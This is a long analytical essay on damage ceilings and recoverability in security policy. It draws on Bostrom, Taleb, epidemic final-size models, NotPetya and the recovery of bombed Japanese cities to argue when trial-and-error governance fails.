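# Bounded and Unbounded Harm: When Societies Can Learn from Attacks and When They Cannot

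## What a damage ceiling is and why it matters for security

The damage ceiling of an attack is the most damage that kind of attack can do, given the technology, the targets and the defences in place. A truck bomb has a low ceiling, perhaps a large building and the streets around it. A single nuclear warhead has a much higher one, roughly a city. The ceiling for an engineered contagious disease is harder to estimate, and the worst cases researchers discuss threaten civilization or the human species. Security agencies commonly ask how likely an attack is to succeed and how much it costs to stop. The damage ceiling is a separate quantity that affects how much error in those two estimates a society can tolerate.

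A damage ceiling is the most harm an attack can do, and most attacks fall well short of it. Ceilings also vary with preparation. The same pathogen has a lower ceiling in a country that has stockpiled a vaccine than in one that hasn't.

### Bounded, unbounded and recoverable harm

Harm is bounded when its damage ceiling lies well below the level of civilization, for example at one city or one economic sector. Harm is unbounded when it has no such ceiling, meaning that no barrier, physical limit or defence would stop the damage short of civilization or humanity as a whole. Unbounded harm is still finite, since even an attack that killed every living person would kill about eight billion people.

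Bounded harm can still be enormous. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which might destroy the cities it hit but would not, in his view, threaten humanity's long-term potential. The paper sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect (one person, a locality or country, or the whole world), and by intensity. Harms are "endurable" if the victims can recover from them or learn to live with them, and "terminal" if they annihilate or permanently cripple the victims. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. At the global level, Bostrom classes the thinning of the ozone layer as endurable and existential risks as terminal, because they would wipe out intelligent life originating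 on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

The size of a harm does not by itself determine whether a society can recover from it. A harm is recoverable if the affected society survives and can still repair the damage and change its policy. It is unrecoverable if the society permanently loses that ability. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually rebuild. A small nation, however, can suffer a terminal harm that the rest of the world barely notices. In this report, "recoverable" therefore means recoverable for civilization or humanity unless the text names a smaller society. Bounded harm is usually recoverable at that level and unbounded harm often is not, but the two pairs of terms are not synonyms.

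In risk analysis, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes a related distinction between localized harm that does not spread and harm that propagates and leaves widespread, irreversible damage. The paper concerns the side effects of technologies and policies, but its observation that a miscalculation does bounded damage when harm stays local applies directly to attacks as well. A government that underestimates a local danger suffers the damage and can then revise its estimate. The paper compares irreversible harm to a gambler losing his entire fortune, which leaves him unable to return to the table.

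### Two ways of governing a danger

Trial-and-error governance means allowing an activity, observing its failures and then correcting the rules. Much of ordinary safety policy developed this way. Bostrom listed dangerous animals, car accidents, the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters, two world wars and several epidemics among the hazards that shaped how people now manage risk. Engineers do the same when they release an early version of a product, watch what goes wrong and fix it.

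Preventive control covers measures meant to stop an attack before it happens, such as licences for dangerous work, controls on materials, surveillance and outright bans. These measures burden everybody, including the great majority who never intended harm, whether or not an attack was coming.

Most policies mix preventive control with trial and error. Airports screen passengers before anyone has done anything, then revise the screening after a bomb gets through. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether luck or deliberate protection kept a society safe. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) took up this question in *Averting Catastrophe*, because toxic chemicals and nuclear power had given the United States several close calls but no catastrophe. The dispute over damage ceilings is about whether to rely mainly on prevention or on trial and error when a society might not recover from the next failure.

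### Attacks and accidents

*Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* lists whether barriers can contain a hazard and whether somebody is steering it as separate properties of a decision. The second property separates attacks from accidents, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may look for the weakest building. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, examined how this affects probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed to estimate the likelihood and consequences of failures. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Keeping the ranking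 secret does not solve the problem. Suppose that plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. A heavy defence against one plan cuts its toll to 100,000, and a light defence against both cuts either toll to 200,000. Based on these odds, the attacker should choose B, so the defender puts the whole defence there. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B would work will switch to A in the four cases out of ten where it would not. Defending B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, and splitting the defence saves 576,000. *Nature plays with dice* uses a simple linear model to reach a related conclusion, that a defender facing chance should concentrate money on the priority sites where it has the most effect, but a defender facing an adversary should spread it to lower the possible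 damage at the most vulnerable sites. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, reported a National Research Council committee's finding that the 2006 bioterrorism assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security failed to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. Attackers also respond to threats and visible defences, so deterrence can work on them. The main consequence for damage ceilings is that past averages are a weak guide, because an attacker who wants the worst case can search for the conditions that produce it, whereas accidents reach it only by bad luck.

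### What a cost ratio leaves out

Discussions of dangerous technology often turn on offense dominance, the condition in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. One common way to measure it is a ratio:

balance = cost of a successful attack ÷ cost of preventing it

The balance is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, so a value above 1 favours the defender and a value below 1 favours the attacker. An essay on The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, illustrates the ratio with invented countries. If invading half of a mountainous neighbour costs three times as much as holding the invader off, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour. If a country with a long exposed coast must spend twice as much as its invader, the balance is 1:2 in the attacker's favour.

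Scholars do not all use the term in this way. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Stephen Van Evera called a situation "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual, because in his view conquest is almost never easier than defence. People who agree on every fact about a weapon can therefore still disagree about whether it is offense dominant.

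Even with an agreed definition, the ratio depends on the attacker's objective, not only on the technology. In the essay's example, the balance is 3:1 when the attacker targets half of the mountainous country. It falls to 1:1 when the attacker targets all of it, because the small population cannot cover the whole territory. An analyst can account for this by stating the objective alongside each ratio.

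The missing damage ceiling is a more serious gap. The ratio compares costs and leaves out the harm a successful attack causes. This mattered little in the older literature on conquest, where the objective was territory and everyone knew roughly what losing it would mean. But when writers apply the same ratio to computer intrusions and pandemics, a 1:2 balance can describe either a week of cancelled flights or the death of most of a population.

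The Course Correct's longest example shows how this can mislead a government, although the essay uses it to show that there is no single balance to improve. A country called Countryland builds impenetrable walls against two neighbours. The essay measures the effect with a compound balance, which multiplies the ratio when one side attacks by the ratio when the other does. With the first neighbour, the walls improve Countryland's compound balance from 1:2 to 3:1. The second neighbour has secretly stockpiled a highly transmissible biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The walls remove much of that fear, and the compound balance with this neighbour becomes, say, 1:50. The essay then tries averaging the two results with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, and gets about 1:4.

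That average gives an invasion and a plague the same weight. The essay calls the right way to combine balances an open question and suggests weighting each conflict by its expected harm. This helps, but the harm must be estimated separately because the ratio doesn't measure it. An analyst could also build the stakes into the measure by counting what each side gains or loses as well as what it spends. Even then, a single number for the stakes would not show whether a defeated defender gets another chance to defend itself.

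### Two worlds with the same ratio

Two imagined worlds illustrate the gap. Each has eight billion people and faces a hundred attempted attacks over a century, stopping all but one. In both, a successful attack costs three times as much as preventing it, a 3:1 balance in favour of defence.

In the capped world, the available weapons can destroy at most a city district of 20,000 people. In the uncapped world, the first successful attack can end civilization. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it kills everyone. Until that attack, the two worlds' security ministries could publish identical annual reports, showing the same spending and the same record of foiling every plot.

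Afterwards they have nothing in common. The capped world buries up to 20,000 people. Investigators trace the route the attackers took, find perhaps that a supplier never checked its customers, and the legislature changes the rule. Had the defences been far worse, the loss would still have had a limit:

total loss ≤ number of successful attacks × damage ceiling

In the capped world, fifty successful attacks would kill at most a million people, a horrifying toll equal to about one person in 8,000. Total deaths in the uncapped world also can't exceed the number of successes times the most deaths one success can cause, but that limit isn't reassuring, because a single success could kill everyone.

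The uncapped world's damage ceiling is 400,000 times higher than the capped world's. Better defences could in principle make up the difference, but to bring the expected deaths per attempt down to the capped world's level, they would have to cut the chance of success from one in a hundred to one in forty million. A modest improvement in a cost ratio would fall far short of that.

The two worlds would not be equivalent even if their expected deaths were the same. Unlike a society that loses everything, one that loses a district keeps its investigators, its records and a government that can act on what they find. Taleb and colleagues argued that losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because it also removes the future. They went on to treat the harm of ruin as effectively infinite, which is hard to accept in full. If any chance of ruin carries infinite expected harm,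 then every policy that leaves some chance of it is equally bad, including the most cautious policy anyone can devise, and the calculation no longer helps a government choose. The comparison between the two worlds needs only the weaker claim that total loss is disproportionately worse than partial loss.

This setup is simplified. Real governments seldom know their damage ceiling exactly, and people in the uncapped world have ninety-nine foiled attacks to study before their disaster. They could also run exercises or learn from attacks with weaker weapons, but they cannot use their worst failure as a lesson.

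The capped world seems able to correct its security policy after failures, while the uncapped world does not. Bostrom concluded that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error" and that such risks require foresight and decisive preventive action, despite the moral and economic costs. The following sections set out this argument for prevention premise by premise and test each premise against its critics, the evidence on how societies learn from attacks, and the dangers of preventive control.

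## What caps the damage from an attack, and what removes the cap

The ceiling of 20,000 deaths per attack in the capped world described above was an assumption, but real ceilings come from specific mechanisms. A bomb releases a fixed amount of energy, an outbreak dies out if each case infects too few people, and an arsenal holds a limited number of weapons. A computer worm reaches only the machines it can run on, and a government that has lost a city may decide not to start a war. These mechanisms fail in different ways, so anyone estimating a ceiling has to know which one applies.

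### Energy

An explosion pushes its energy outward into a volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure therefore grows only with the cube root of its yield, meaning the energy it releases:

radius₂ ÷ radius₁ = (yield₂ ÷ yield₁)^(1/3)

A bomb with a thousand times the yield produces the same blast pressure ten times as far away. A 100-kiloton bomb produces at about 1,860 feet the pressure that a one-kiloton bomb produces at 400 feet, if the height of the burst increases by the same factor as the distance. Full-scale nuclear tests confirmed this rule up to the megaton range.

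The radius a bomb devastates grows with the cube root of its yield, and the area grows with the square of that radius, so a thousandfold yield devastates about a hundred times as much ground. An attacker who divided the same energy among a thousand small bombs could in principle devastate ten times that area, so the cube root limits a single explosion much more tightly than it limits an arsenal.

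Direct radiation from a nuclear explosion also has a short reach. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* puts the effective limit for gamma rays and neutrons at several kilometres of sea-level air, and notes that blast or heat would probably kill most people close enough to receive a lethal dose. Fallout and fire do not follow the cube-root rule, because wind carries fallout and fire depends on the available fuel.

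Nobody has to maintain the cap on how much damage a blast can do. Unlike most of the other caps, it holds even if the police are incompetent and the attacker is brilliant.

### Contagion

An infectious disease does not weaken with distance, because each victim can become a new source. The important quantity is R, the average number of people whom each case infects. Suppose an attack infects one person. That person infects R others, who infect R² others between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

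1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

The expected total number of infections grows without limit as R approaches 1. If the attack infects 1,000 people directly, the expected total is 1,000 times larger than if it infects one, so the damage still scales with the attacker's own effort.

When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, which cannot be right for a real population. The formula assumes an endless supply of people to infect, whereas a real outbreak slows as it uses them up. Epidemiologists use the final-size equation instead:

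z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

Here z is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, and R₀ is the value of R at the start, when nobody is immune. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains the equation through the people who escape infection. Their share of the population, 1 − z, equals each person's chance of avoiding an infection pressure of R₀z from everyone who falls ill, which is exp(−R₀z). Because z appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. For R₀ = 2, putting 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.798, so about 80% of the population catches the disease.

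| New cases per case at the start | Expected result of one introduced case |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cases in all |
| 0.9 | 10 cases in all |
| 0.99 | 100 cases in all |
| 1.1 | 18% of the population, if the outbreak takes off |
| 1.5 | 58% of the population, if the outbreak takes off |
| 2 | 80% of the population, if the outbreak takes off |
| 3 | 94% of the population, if the outbreak takes off |

The condition in the table matters because the first few patients may by chance infect nobody, even when R₀ is well above 1. If the outbreak does take off, its final size rises sharply as R₀ crosses the threshold of 1, as *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) also describes. In a country of 100 million people, moving from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the result from about ten cases to nearly 18 million. Above the threshold, the number of people the attacker infects directly has little effect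 on the final share infected, although a thousand initial cases make the outbreak far more likely to take off than one does.

The equation assumes that each transmission reaches a randomly chosen member of the population and that everyone is equally susceptible, as *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) explains. Real populations violate these assumptions. People infect their families and colleagues first, and they stay at home when they hear that a disease is killing their neighbours. The final size is therefore best read as what would happen if nobody reacted. Vaccines, isolation and caution all lower R, and a society that can push it below 1 caps the outbreak. Unlike the cap on blast damage, this one lasts only while people work to maintain it.

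The death toll also depends on what share of infected people die. In a world of eight billion people, a disease with R₀ = 2 would infect about 6.4 billion. If it killed 1% of them, 64 million people would die, which is close to the toll of the Second World War and less than 1% of humanity.

### Stockpiles

The number of weapons that exist limits the damage an attacker can do. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) treats this difficulty as luck. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts do not believe any terrorist group or other non-state body has ever had one.

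Governments can raise this ceiling themselves by building more weapons. The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. In Bostrom's judgement, that was more than enough to devastate civilization, although the damage each warhead could do was still limited.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows what would happen if the materials for a nuclear weapon were not scarce. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government can guard a few tonnes of enriched uranium, but it could not keep people from getting materials this common.

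Weapons that copy themselves get around stockpile limits in another way. A pathogen multiplies inside its victims, so the attacker needs only enough for the first infections. Controls on materials can still prevent the first release, but they do little to limit the damage after it.

### Dependence on a shared system

Malicious software can also copy itself, and its reach depends on how many organisations share the same software and connections. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable by encrypting their data. The attackers targeted Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices by planting it in an accounting program called M.E.Doc. According to *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, the Ukrainian government required every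 vendor in the country to use M.E.Doc for tax reporting. Multinational companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries therefore had M.E.Doc on their networks too.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how NotPetya spread between computers. It used EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017, and Mimikatz, which finds administrators' passwords in a computer's memory. Microsoft had already issued a patch against EternalBlue. But NotPetya could enter one unpatched computer, collect the passwords there and use them to log in to patched ones, so a company that had updated nearly all of its computers could still lose them.

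Estimates of the damage are uncertain. The usual figure is $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies that reported direct losses totaling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. They then compared the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms that did not buy from them, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. The two sums come close to $10 billion, but this is weak evidence for that figure because the study left out firms in Ukraine, where the attack hit hardest. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported that the first version of the study put the customers' losses at $15 billion, an estimate the economists had cut by about half a year later.

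Several things limited the losses. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, while its staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. Customers with several alternative suppliers lost less than those with few, and Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the customers' own customers. Banks also kept lending to firms that needed cash. The Liberty Street Economics post warns that the attack could have been more devastating if it had disabled banks too.

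The maximum damage from this kind of attack therefore depends on how much of the economy relies on one system and whether people have another way to do the work. Both can change without any action by an attacker. For example, a company that replaces its paper procedures and its second supplier with one efficient platform increases the damage that an attack on that platform could do.

### Escalation

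A nuclear bomb's energy limits how much it can destroy, but a government that loses a city to one may retaliate. If its enemy then strikes back, the ceiling rises from one city to whatever both arsenals can destroy. An analyst who states a ceiling for a nuclear attack should therefore say whether it includes the war that might follow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack kills a million people and has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion. The risk of war adds ten million expected deaths, ten times as many as the attack itself causes. A group with a single weapon could cause far more harm than the weapon could by itself if it tricked two nuclear powers into fighting.

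Leaders decide each step of an escalation, so this cap depends on what they want and fear. Many nuclear strategists think that relations between the superpowers became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all at once. Before then, American war plans had leaned more towards striking first in a crisis.

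Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario removes this protection. He imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, and missile launches so hard to detect that neither side could fire back in time. Whichever side attacked first would expect to survive fairly well, and the other would face destruction. Two governments that both preferred peace might then start a war out of fear that the other was about to attack. The bombs have the same yield as in the real Cold War, but each side has a stronger incentive to strike first.

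Distance used to limit escalation as well. Cirillo and Taleb point out in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East could now start a world war.

### One attack and a campaign

A cap can apply to one attack or to a whole series of them, and confusing the two leads to mistakes in both directions. Bostrom's cases illustrate the difference. He defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic countermeasures, and a disaster could do that without killing everyone.

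In a world of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. An attacker with bombs that each killed every inhabitant of a city of a million people would have to destroy 1,200 such cities. At ten cities a month, that would take ten years:

1.2 billion deaths ÷ 1 million per city = 1,200 cities

1,200 cities ÷ 10 per month = 120 months

No single bomb comes close to the threshold, but in the "easy nukes" world many uncoordinated bombings could together reach it. Bostrom argues that in a large population some people will always want to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, so if anyone could do it, hundreds would. The economy would probably collapse well before the 1,200th city was destroyed, because people would flee urban areas and governments would start confiscating batteries and glass.

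Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" case is less clear. A team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. To destroy ten cities a month, 120 teams would have to be working at any time, with none of their 600 members caught. A weapon of that size would also kill far fewer than a million people in most places. If each bomb killed 100,000, the campaign would need 12,000 bombs and take a century. He concludes that this case "might not quite rise to the level" of a civilizational vulnerability and that most cities would plausibly escape.

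He then changes only the weapon. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people work for the same year but produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Suppose that a hundred teams try and each has a 1% chance of success. If they are building nuclear devices, the expected result is one damaged city. But if they are making the biological agent, the chance that at least one team succeeds and can kill billions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

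A bombing campaign also gives its victims months or years to respond, and they learn more about how the attackers work from each explosion. A biological attack may be too late to prevent by the time anyone knows it has begun.

A society may still recover after passing Bostrom's threshold. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which ended in 280, killed about 19% of the people then alive. Estimates of ancient death tolls are unreliable, and the killing went on for decades, so the comparison with a single event is imperfect. But if the figure is roughly right, humanity has already lived through losses above the 15% mark.

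### Estimating the tail when the population is finite

The size of the world's population limits even "unbounded" harm, which complicates estimating the risk of extreme events from historical data. The record contains many small wars and a few enormous ones that account for much of the total deaths. Statisticians call such data fat-tailed. Simple extrapolation from it can suggest that the average death toll is infinite, which is impossible with a finite population.

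Cirillo and Taleb worked on this problem with data on 565 armed conflicts of the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They scaled each toll to the present population and then stretched the numbers with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

where Y is the toll, L is the smallest toll under study and H is the world population, 7.2 billion when they wrote. The formula barely moves ordinary values. A war that kills 73 million people becomes one of about 73.4 million. Near the limit the stretching is severe: 3.6 billion deaths become about 5 billion, 6.5 billion become almost 17 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinite.

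The stretched data have no upper limit, so standard methods for extreme values apply to them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter measures how fat the tail is. They found a value of about 1.59, and any value of 1 or more means that the distribution's average is infinite. They then converted the fitted curve back to real deaths, where the average has to be finite. For wars above a threshold of 145,000 casualties, the resulting "shadow mean" was about 37 million deaths, twice the recorded average of 18 million. On this account, the historical average is too low because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that the curve allows.

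The result does not depend much on the exact population. Raising H to nine billion moves the shadow mean to only about 40 million. But the method assumes the value of H. The wars in the data cannot show whether any weapon could kill everyone, and most of them took place before anybody had a weapon that might.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the same technique to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. The evidence is weaker than it was for wars. The shape parameter was 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which puts it little more than one standard error above 1, compared with more than four for wars.

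Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the epidemic data and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a finite average, could explain them about as well as a fatter-tailed one. He generated 72 artificial epidemics from a log-normal distribution, and their diagnostic graphs were nearly the same as those Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a fatter tail. The log-normal curve fitted significantly better across the full range of sizes, but Corral could not rule out the fatter tail for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

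In practice, the difference is that Corral's alternative gives the most extreme events a lower probability. The probability of a very large epidemic is not negligible under either curve. The historical record has too few large cases to show how likely an epidemic is to come close to the ceiling, and it is even less informative about a designed pathogen.

### Where the ceiling itself is in dispute

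For some dangers, experts disagree about the mechanism, so calculation can't give a reliable ceiling on the damage. The "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario assumes an agent that can kill billions. An outbreak with R₀ = 2 would kill 15% of humanity only if it killed about 19% of the people it infected and nobody slowed its spread. Whether anyone could make such an agent and whether frightened populations would fail to slow it are separate questions, and we can't answer either with the final-size equation.

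The maximum damage from a nuclear war is also hard to estimate. Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the climate. If one happened, crops could fail in countries that no bomb had hit, and an upper limit on damage based only on blast, fire and radiation would be much too low. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay aloft.

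In nuclear testing, the harm from a mistake depends on the type of error. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so two and a half times the expected yield extended it by only about a third.

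Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed them. If they had been wrong, cube-root scaling would not have limited the damage, because the reaction would have had new fuel wherever it spread.

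Bostrom uses Castle Bravo to argue that the risk in such cases can come mostly from errors in the analysis. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw that hides a 1% chance of disaster. The real risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. More study can reduce that risk, but a government may think it lacks the time. Bostrom suggests that if the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure, they might still have gone ahead with the test for fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

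## When a society can recover, and when it cannot

Whether a society can recover depends heavily on what survives. Very large death tolls make recovery harder, but a society can rebuild after losing a tenth of its people, and it can permanently lose what it had even when hardly anyone dies.

### Size and recoverability

Bostrom's grid sorts harms by scope and, separately, by whether they are endurable or terminal. A harm can be terminal even when its victims survive, as a life sentence is for a prisoner and permanent enslavement is for a people. The same event can be endurable at one scope and terminal at another. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as a global, endurable harm because humanity could eventually recover, but it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

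Replacing scope with the death toll gives a simpler table:

| Deaths as a share of humanity | Recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Large | The Black Death | Human extinction |
| Small or none | The bombing of Hiroshima | The loss of a species or a small people; a permanent world tyranny |

In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population. These figures come from A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Europe's population took two centuries to return to its earlier level, but the plague did little lasting damage to the continent's technology or economy.

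The dodo is the opposite case. Its extinction in the seventeenth century made no country less safe, but no later change of policy has reversed it. The Taíno, the native people of the island of Hispaniola, are a far graver example. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* quote an estimate that they were virtually extinct within fifty years of Columbus's arrival. Estimates of their original population range from 60,000 to 8 million, so the size of the loss is very uncertain, but there is little doubt that it is irreversible. People with Taíno ancestors still live in the Caribbean, but the society Columbus encountered no longer exists.

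The destruction of the Taíno left the rest of humanity able to change course, but a permanent tyranny over the whole world would not, even if it killed few people. This would be true whether the regime took power by conquest or grew out of security measures. Bostrom classed stifling eras as endurable only if they were transitory. This is hard to judge at the time, because people in the tenth year of a dictatorship can't tell whether it will last another ten years or another thousand.

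### What has to survive

A society can correct its policy after an attack only if it has someone able to learn, evidence of what happened, and the power to act on that evidence. It can lose any one of these without losing the others.

Extinction leaves no one to learn from it, and a lesser catastrophe might leave survivors who are too busy looking for food to learn. After a local disaster, outsiders can learn from what happened. Other governments can study a genocide and change their laws, although this does nothing for the people who died. A global disaster leaves no outsiders, so the scope of a harm affects whether anyone can learn from it, even when two harms are equally final for their victims.

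People can survive a disaster that destroys the evidence of its cause. Suppose a disease kills most of a population, and the survivors cannot tell whether it came from wild animals, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Each explanation calls for different rules. If the disease came from a laboratory whose records burned and whose staff died, the survivors might ban the trade in wild animals and do nothing about the real source.

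Under a permanent tyranny, the missing condition for recovery is political power. The regime's opponents may know exactly which weakness in the old constitution let it take over, and they may have the documents to prove it, but they can't change the law. Japan after the Second World War shows that a country can begin to rebuild physically before it regains political power. Its cities began to grow again during the Allied occupation, while foreign authorities had the final say over national policy. Japan regained control of its policy when the occupation ended in 1952.

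The three conditions determine only whether correction is possible, so a society that meets all of them can still learn the wrong lesson or none at all.

### How bombed cities recovered

The best measured case of recovery is that of Japanese cities after the Allied bombing. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used the bombing to test why cities are where they are. If a city's size depends mostly on accidents of history, destroying half of it should change its rank permanently. But if geography matters more, people should come back to the same harbours and plains.

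The bombing hit 66 cities. It destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half of all the structures in those cities, and two-thirds of their productive capacity. It killed 300,000 people and made 40% of the population homeless. Davis and Weinstein compared these cities with others that the bombers had barely touched, using population counts from 1925 to 1965 for 303 cities. Leaving out other influences, their central equation is

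postwar growth = (ρ − 1) × wartime shock

where growth and shock both refer to a city's share of the national population, and ρ is the fraction of the shock that remains at the end of the period. If the damage is permanent, ρ is 1 and the shock has no effect on later growth. If the city recovers completely, ρ is 0 and the coefficient is −1, meaning that it regains whatever it lost. A city's population in 1947 also reflected how fast it had been growing before the war, so Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of the change that the bombing caused.

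For growth between 1947 and 1960 the coefficient was −1.048, so the typical city had regained its former relative size within about 15 years of the war's end. Returning to an earlier growth path is a harder test, because a city that was growing quickly before the war has to grow more to catch up. When Davis and Weinstein took prewar growth into account, the coefficient for 1960 was −0.76, meaning bombed cities had recovered about three-quarters of their lost growth. By 1965 it was −1.03, so the recovery was complete in less than 20 years. Government money earmarked for rebuilding made little difference. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it contributed less than one percentage point of cumulative growth that ranged from 55% to 96%.

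One objection is that most of the missing residents were refugees, many of whom may have gone home. In the 144 cities with recorded casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most cities.

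Later work found the same resilience in individual industries and within a single city. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and found that a city typically recovered its share of manufacturing as well as its population. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* used data on city blocks in Hiroshima and found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years. The location's natural advantages did not explain this, which complicates the geographical account. People may have returned to the centre partly because they expected others to return.

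The Japanese data provide limited evidence about larger disasters. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population, so if every city in Japan had shrunk by half, their method would have shown no loss. The bombed cities also belonged to a country that still had working farms, railways and towns. About 80% of the cities in the sample, with 37% of the urban population, were virtually untouched. In Hiroshima, a bank reopened, some trains ran and water pumps worked within days. Rome, by contrast, declined in the fifth century as the western empire around it collapsed, and according to A Happier World it did not surpass its ancient peak population until the 1930s. The two cities differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that recovery depends heavily on what is left outside the damaged area.

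The attackers also learned from the campaign. American crews had practised on mock Japanese cities in Utah, but they worked out the most destructive pattern for dropping incendiaries only through real raids. Even when a society can learn from an attack, the attacker may also be better prepared for the next one.

### Could humanity recover from a global collapse?

After a worldwide collapse, no undamaged country could send food or engineers. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched civilizational recovery for several organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, defines such a collapse as the simultaneous failure of nearly all the world's critical systems for more than six months. These include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. She asked how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation, and considered three cases:

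| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None of importance | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

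She is optimistic partly because she puts the minimum viable population, the number of people needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at only 100 to 1,000. Survivors could also live on stored food and salvaged goods for perhaps one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish. She thinks the chance of extinction passes 50% only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

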